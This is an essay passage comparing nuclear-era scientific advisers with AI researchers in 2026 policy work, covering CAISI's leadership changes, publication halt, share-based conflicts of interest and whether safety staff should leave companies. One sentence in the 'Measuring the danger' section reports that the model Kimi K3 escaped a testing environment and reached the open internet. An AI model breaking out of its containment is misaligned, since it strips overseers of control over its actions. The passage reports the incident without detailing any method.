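Eight cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent because the same people appear in several of them. Garwin served on PSAC, belonged to JASON, sat on an OTA panel and discussed deep cuts with Velikhov. Bethe and York appear almost as often. If Garwin was unusually stubborn or unusually well protected by his job at IBM, his example has been counted several times.

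The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Burja and Lerangis started with Szilard and Bohr, who are famous partly because they failed, while writers on arms control naturally start with the treaties. Neither approach would pick up an adviser who privately talked a general out of a bad idea.

Many of the best accounts come from participants. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* relates that von Hippel, whose histories cover much of this ground, became chairman of the Federation of American Scientists in 1979 and then joined the movement for a nuclear freeze. A 2014 letter in Physics Today complained that he gave no credit to the Reagan and first Bush administrations and did not mention that the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in Europe in response to a new Soviet missile. A history written by Reagan's officials would no doubt have the opposite gaps. Documents can sometimes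 correct both, but Bernstein reports that the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers on national-security grounds, so they can no longer check Wilson's most important sources there.

Scientists' influence is hard to judge, mainly because most outcomes had several causes. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed the Cuban Missile Crisis as well as the petitions. Parents also had their own reasons to worry about the tests. A community project in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth and found easily measurable strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests.

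In the missile-defense dispute, the Pentagon greatly helped the critics by choosing sites in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities. The long-range interceptors there would have carried warheads about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* credits public opposition to these sites, rather than Garwin's physics, with forcing Nixon to negotiate.

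The order of events helps a little in separating the physicists' influence from that of the suburban protests. Nixon moved the sites away from the cities in March 1969, which removed the suburbs' main grievance, yet half the Senate still voted against the system that August. Protest alone does not easily explain that vote. But senators were by then also angry about Vietnam and military spending, and the suburban protests had led many of them to listen to physicists. The protests and the physicists' arguments probably depended on each other for their effect, so their contributions cannot be separated.

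Even the value of the ABM Treaty is debatable. Worry about Soviet missile defenses had already led the United States to put several warheads on each missile, and the treaty did not remove them. Both countries were on their way to 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles when they agreed to limit missile defenses.

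## AI researchers in policy work, and how their position differs

Most of the nuclear scientists worked for universities or government laboratories, whereas AI researchers who take up policy work mostly come from the companies that build and sell the technology. In April 2026, one such researcher lost the top job at the US government's AI testing center, reportedly because of the company he had worked for.

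### A testing center without a permanent director

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and security flaws. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in fall 2026. The last two letters of CAISSI stand for "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

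The Commerce Department's AI center needs companies to cooperate, because its testing depends on what they choose to share. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). These agreements built on earlier voluntary ones.

The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns to lead CAISI that April. He had done research at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Accounts of his removal differ. By one account, he took the job and lost it within days. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also says the administration pushed him out after four days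 over his ties to the company.

According to the other account, Burns never fully started. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) repeated this account in July.

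The two accounts may describe the same few days, since a new employee can still be filling out forms four days into a job. They differ more on the reason. The Commerce Department gave none, but the Post's explanation is plausible because the administration was openly quarreling with Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". Even so, according to Mitchell, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company had given only about 40 organizations access to it.

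If the Post was right, Burns lost credibility because of his former employer's position before he had given the government any advice. Oppenheimer's accusers, by contrast, had to list things he himself had said and done.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had no such history. He resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, became acting director and still held both jobs in November. In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, and asked why.

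### The halt to published research

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

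The order, which Trump signed on June 2, gave much of the work to other agencies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that the order authorized the NSA to decide when a model was advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

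The obvious justification for secrecy here is that a detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks could help an attacker, much as the APS panel's chapters on defeating space weapons might have helped the Soviet Union. But not all of CAISI's reports carried this risk. Some described security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so that American businesses could avoid them. The Republican senator Ted Budd wanted such work to continue, and *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces his letter to the White House. Khanna complained that CAISI had also stopped publishing what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study them and publish evaluations as appropriate.

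The halt was partial. In July CAISI and its British counterpart released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. So officials seem to have kept the power to decide which findings to release, the same control that sponsors had over JASON's reports.

### Closer to the White House

On October 12 a news site reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to AI decision-making.

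The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in a November 8 report, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the center more prominence and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

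Both predictions have support in the nuclear record. PSAC was most influential when its members could easily see Eisenhower, but this dependence on the president left it unprotected when Nixon lost interest. CAISI's staff have also moved closer, but on weaker terms than PSAC's members had. They have no permanent director to speak for them, and an informal reporting line is easy to change without outsiders noticing.

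There is little sign so far that CAISI's advice has changed a major decision. NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months* describes the center as on the sidelines of some of the administration's biggest choices about AI. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent brought the worry that Mythos might endanger the financial system to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Bessent may have drawn on technical advice, but he was the one with access to Wiles. CAISI could still have influenced classified decisions that outsiders will not learn about for years, as happened with much of PSAC's work.

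### Companies own the technology

In 1945 the American government owned the bombs, the factories and most of the relevant secrets, whereas AI belongs mainly to companies. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two.

Researchers have less influence when they advise the government on AI because private companies own the models. When PSAC persuaded Eisenhower that missile defense would not work, he could decline to deploy it. An official convinced that an AI model is dangerous may have no clear power to stop its release, and under the June order the company decides whether to submit the model.

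The government still has considerable power, though. On June 12, 2026, it imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after suspicions arose that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline, and Lutnick did not lift the restrictions for nearly three weeks. An adviser who could affect an order like that would have as much influence as most of the nuclear scientists had.

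Researchers inside a company may have more influence than before, because their chief executive decides what to release. They can also reach officials through their employer. During the June dispute, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to meet with the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). Few people could have known more about the models than these staff, but they represented a company whose products were offline, so officials had reason to wonder whether an independent expert would have said the same.

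The risk of co-optation is higher for AI researchers because both companies and governments can now benefit from their reputations. A company can cite its safety researchers when it asks the public or Congress for trust, and a government can cite the same people after they join it. In either case, the test of co-optation is whether the institution changed what it does in return.

Private ownership has a mixed effect on the credibility researchers risk in policy work. Condon had to leave a private company in 1954 because the government would not clear him for secret work. Most jobs at AI companies require no clearance, so a researcher who falls out with the government can usually still earn a living. But companies have political enemies, and a researcher can inherit them, as Burns seems to have learned.

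### What a researcher's shares are worth

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, whose value depends on the company's success. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Suppose a researcher holds 10,000 of them. The holding is worth

10,000 × $83 = $830,000.

JASON's 2019 contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration gives an upper limit on what the members of an advisory group could have earned from it. Exchange Monitor put the contract at $5 million over eight months. JASON now has about 70 members. If it had as many then, and if every dollar had gone to them as consulting fees, the average would have been

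$5,000,000 ÷ 70 ≈ $71,400.

The true average must have been lower, because the contract also had to pay for running the studies. The table below shows how a fall in the share price would affect holdings of different sizes.

| Holding | Value at $83 a share | Loss if the price falls 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares | $83,000 | $8,300 |
| 10,000 shares | $830,000 | $83,000 |
| 100,000 shares | $8,300,000 | $830,000 |

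A fall of about 9 percent would cost the researcher with 10,000 shares as much as the highest possible average JASON fee. Prices can move much further. By December 4 the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which would have added roughly $374,000 to the holding in two weeks.

The stakes differ in how directly they depend on the advice, as well as in size. A JASON member got the same fee whether or not a study pleased the Pentagon, although an unwelcome study might make the next contract less likely. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company can lose money directly from a policy that delays a release or restricts sales, though most advice would barely move the share price of so large a company. The conflict of interest is serious when the researcher advises on a rule for the whole industry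 or on a dispute involving that company, and slight when the subject is, say, the wording of a technical standard.

Shares therefore make advisers lose more credibility, even when the shares don't affect their judgment. It is less certain that shares make co-optation more likely. In a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic shareholder admitted to many sources of bias, including a stable, high-status job, a social circle at work and the pleasure of being in the know. The commenter felt sure that the shares contributed only a tiny fraction of the total bias. People are poor judges of their own motives, but the nuclear cases partly support the commenter's view, since Foster and Agnew defended the weapons programs for decades without needing shares in them.

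Giving up shares can restore some credibility. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could end humanity. He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, and that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Scoop*, 2026). Giving them up is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

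A researcher can also come under suspicion without owning any shares. From 2021 Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar, worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, where he helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. His center at Georgetown had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces these links. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that AI companies were using staff hired this way to shape policy from the inside.

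Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Anthropic asked the next administration to keep the chip limits, but that was in 2025, after Buchanan had done his work. Cahn had the same problem with the missile-defense advisers, because such ties are consistent both with choosing people for their existing views and with influencing those views.

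### Company secrets and state secrets

A nuclear scientist with the right clearances could usually see the relevant evidence, because the government held it. An AI researcher in government may have the highest clearance and still not know how a company trained a model or what its internal tests found. A researcher at the company may know both but not what intelligence agencies have learned about foreign rivals or attackers.

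The June order added government restrictions to those imposed by companies. It created a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A company's own scientists might therefore have to ask the government for its findings on their model.

Two layers of secrecy reduce the influence of anyone who has access to information behind only one of them. They also make co-optation easier to hide. Drell and Goldberger could contradict Foster when he misdescribed the O'Neill report in 1970 because they had seen it. If a company or an official misdescribed a classified test of an AI model, the people who knew enough to object might be bound by a confidentiality agreement, a security clearance or both. Secrecy is also likely to reduce advisers' credibility with outsiders, who cannot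 check the evidence.

Outside AI researchers can test the technology they criticize, an advantage that critics of nuclear weapons never had because no private citizen could test a warhead. Anyone can use a publicly released AI model, and anyone with suitable computers can download and take apart an "open-weight" one. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download. This access helps critics most after a company has released a model, when it may be too late to change the decision to release it.

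### Computing power

Garwin and Bethe needed only simple physics to argue against missile defense in public. Many of the central questions about advanced AI, however, require experiments on the largest models, which need huge numbers of specialized chips. Few organizations have enough of these chips, and few universities can match a leading company's spending on computing.

AI researchers have less of the protection that many nuclear advisers had. A JASON member who displeased the Pentagon could return to a university and keep doing first-rate physics. An AI researcher who returns to a university may be unable to study the newest systems without a company's permission or help. This dependence reduces outsiders' influence and gives insiders a reason to keep quiet, which raises the risk of co-optation. It probably also hurts researchers' credibility, because officials looking for an expert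 on the largest models will mostly find people whom companies pay.

The disadvantage is smaller for some kinds of work. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one, and a researcher who can use the model through a public service may not need direct access to the company's chips. Writing a law, designing an inspection or judging whether a company kept its promises takes even less computing. Government could also reduce the disadvantage by buying computers or requiring companies to give testers access, though CAISI's $10 million a year will not buy much computing or access.

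### Measuring the danger

American and Soviet seismologists disagreed in 1959 about the signal from a one-kiloton explosion, but they were measuring the same thing on the same scale, so more data could narrow the dispute.

Researchers have no comparable scale for the chance that an AI system will escape human control or help someone kill large numbers of people. They can measure parts of the problem, such as how many computer networks a model breaks into during a test or how often its safeguards fail. Incidents also provide evidence. In August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet, according to Khanna. But nobody can calculate from one escape how often a more capable model will escape, or how much harm it would do.

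Disagreement about AI risk lowers researchers' influence, because an official who dislikes one expert's estimate can easily find a different one. Several authors covered in Hatz's review of work on the nuclear analogy contrast this disagreement with the shared alarm after Hiroshima, which led Congress to listen to the atomic scientists in 1945. A major AI disaster might lead governments to listen to AI researchers in the same way, though Klyman and Piliero hope that governments will act without one.

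Weak measurement also makes co-optation harder to detect. A researcher at a company may sincerely choose the more reassuring of two reasonable assumptions, and later measurements may never expose the choice. Weak measurement also increases the risk that a public warning will damage a researcher's credibility. If a researcher gives a disaster a one in ten chance of happening within ten years and it does not happen, the estimate may still have been sound, but many people will remember it as a false alarm.

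Scientists who advised on nuclear weapons also had to rely partly on judgment. Seismologists could measure an explosion but could not determine whether Soviet leaders would cheat on a test ban, and Bethe and Teller disagreed mostly about whether they would. Nobody could measure the risk of nuclear war either. AI researchers lack good measurements for more of the technical question, so more of their advice has to rest on judgment.

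### Whether the analogy misleads

The historian Adam Tooze argued in October 2026 that AI differs from the Manhattan Project in its political economy, meaning who owns a technology, who pays for it and who profits. The facts support him on all three points. The state paid for the first atomic bombs and was their only customer. A scientist at Los Alamos in 1945 could gain fame from the bomb, but nobody could buy shares in it. AI companies, by contrast, raise money from investors and sell to the public.

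If Tooze is right, a researcher moving from an AI company into government has less to learn from the physicists of 1945 than from later people with a commercial interest in weapons. The most direct precedent is Agnew, who found that officials became more suspicious of him when he left Los Alamos to run a reactor company, although he was the same man with the same knowledge. York's attacks on contractors who used Sputnik to sell weapons are also closer to today's disputes than the Franck Report is.

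Despite the differences in political economy, AI companies now face much the same choice between speed and caution that governments faced in 1949, and fear of a rival can push both toward speed.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

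She finds the analogy to nuclear command partly useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that eventually harms millions, so in both cases one person bears enormous responsibility. But a nuclear weapon kills at once, while a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. She wants the government to have more time to deal with these threats.

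When policymakers believe they are in a race, a scientist who recommends delay looks like an obstacle. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee had sound technical doubts about the hydrogen bomb, but Truman's main question was whether the Russians could build one. An AI adviser may get a similar reception from a president who believes he is running a second Manhattan Project. Supporters of the race can answer that a rival may really exist, as one did in 1949, and that pretending otherwise would not change that.

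Hatz defends the analogy, though not as a source of ready-made policies. She sorts the 43 works she reviewed into four groups: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. Their authors repeatedly note that AI is software, advances quickly, comes mostly from private companies and is hard to monitor. Hatz's answer is that a comparison can be useful because of the differences:

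- **It supplies concepts.** Some authors adapt mutual assured destruction to ask whether countries could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. They can then say exactly where the two situations differ.
- **It warns about failures.** One study argues that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.
- **It widens the range of ideas.** Heads of government once seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international authority, so similar proposals for AI are harder to dismiss as absurd.

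Research on scientists' own efforts mainly covers the early years. One study Hatz reviewed found that Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed had limited or ambiguous success. Another notes that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Its author concludes that AI researchers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time.

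Gibbons and Hatz disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gibbons worries about officials who treat the Manhattan Project as a model, while Hatz describes scholars who compare cases and look for the limits of the comparison. A careful comparison can still do harm if a politician reduces it to a slogan. Hatz also reports that several authors warn against firm conclusions, because nobody can rerun nuclear history with different choices.

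### Cold War scientists had employers too

Nuclear scientists had professional and financial interests too, and a comparison with today's company researchers should account for them. Garwin worked for IBM during his years on PSAC. Bethe was a paid consultant to defense contractors while he argued about missile defense. Foster defended Safeguard by citing a committee whose chairman ran an institute that did contract work on missile defense. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore opposed Carter's test ban, which would have taken away much of their laboratories' work.

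People also move between government and industry in AI policy, as they did in nuclear policy. Foster went from the Pentagon to the contractor TRW. Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, announced in 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to build a team on policy for the most advanced models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Critics could reasonably ask whether either man had favored his future employer while in office, though the moves alone don't show that he had.

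These similarities weaken the claim that private employment makes AI researchers useless as advisers. Garwin was also privately employed, and his evidence on the supersonic transport was sound. It helped that his employer had little to gain from his answer. The closest AI equivalent would be a researcher from a company or university that doesn't sell the kind of system under review. Such people exist, but they are less likely to know the newest models well.

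The similarities also leave AI researchers with less excuse for not disclosing their interests. Advisers in the 1960s seldom had to tell the public who paid them, and Bethe's and Garwin's admirers still argue about it sixty years later. An AI researcher can avoid much of that argument by disclosing shares and past employers at the start and staying out of decisions that affect either, though disclosure would probably not have saved Burns, whose time at Anthropic was never a secret.

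### Whether to stay or leave

On October 8, 2026, a month after Coxon's resignation, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio is one of the pioneers of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Frontier companies are those building the most capable models. The people he was urging to leave often say they stay out of concern for safety, which is also why he wants them to go.

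The nuclear record supports the case for leaving an AI company. York questioned the whole arms race only after he left the Pentagon. JASON's members designed the sensor barrier hoping to end the bombing of North Vietnam, but the president adopted the barrier and kept bombing. Primack and von Hippel observed that advisers who stay silent to protect their influence tend never to use it. A safety researcher who plans to object when the really dangerous model arrives may be making the same mistake. Researchers who stay also lend the company their reputation, and they can't control how the company uses it.

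Researchers who stay at AI companies can reply that the companies will build the models anyway. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 for reasons of conscience, and the project finished the bomb on schedule without him. If the most careful people resign, their replacements may care less about safety. Only insiders can test a model before its release or tell a chief executive in time that something is wrong. Similarly, Freeman Dyson stayed in JASON during the Vietnam War so that he could keep talking to the government.

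Whether a researcher should stay at a company depends largely on how easily the company could replace them. A researcher whose successor would do the work just as well loses little influence by leaving, and may gain some as a public critic, while someone who can delay a release loses a lot. Most researchers probably overestimate their influence, because those who stay hear when the company takes their advice but may never learn of decisions it made without them. A dated record of their objections, and of what the company did about each, would help them judge. If several years of objections have changed nothing, the case for staying is weak.

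The effect of resigning also depends on whether people leave alone or together. When Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, it lost one physicist. If most of a company's safety staff resigned in the same month, investors and regulators would notice, and the company might have to make concessions. The risk is that it might instead decide it could manage without the people who left. None of the eight nuclear cases includes a mass resignation from a weapons program, so they provide no evidence about which outcome is more likely.

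Researchers who leave AI companies lose access to new models, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Rotblat's later influence came through Pugwash, which he helped build over many years, and it did not depend on knowing the latest bomb design. A former AI researcher may have much less time to build influence, and also needs somewhere to work. Universities lack computing power. CAISI could use such people, but it has a small budget, no permanent director and limited freedom to publish. Burns may have lost the top job there because he had worked at Anthropic.
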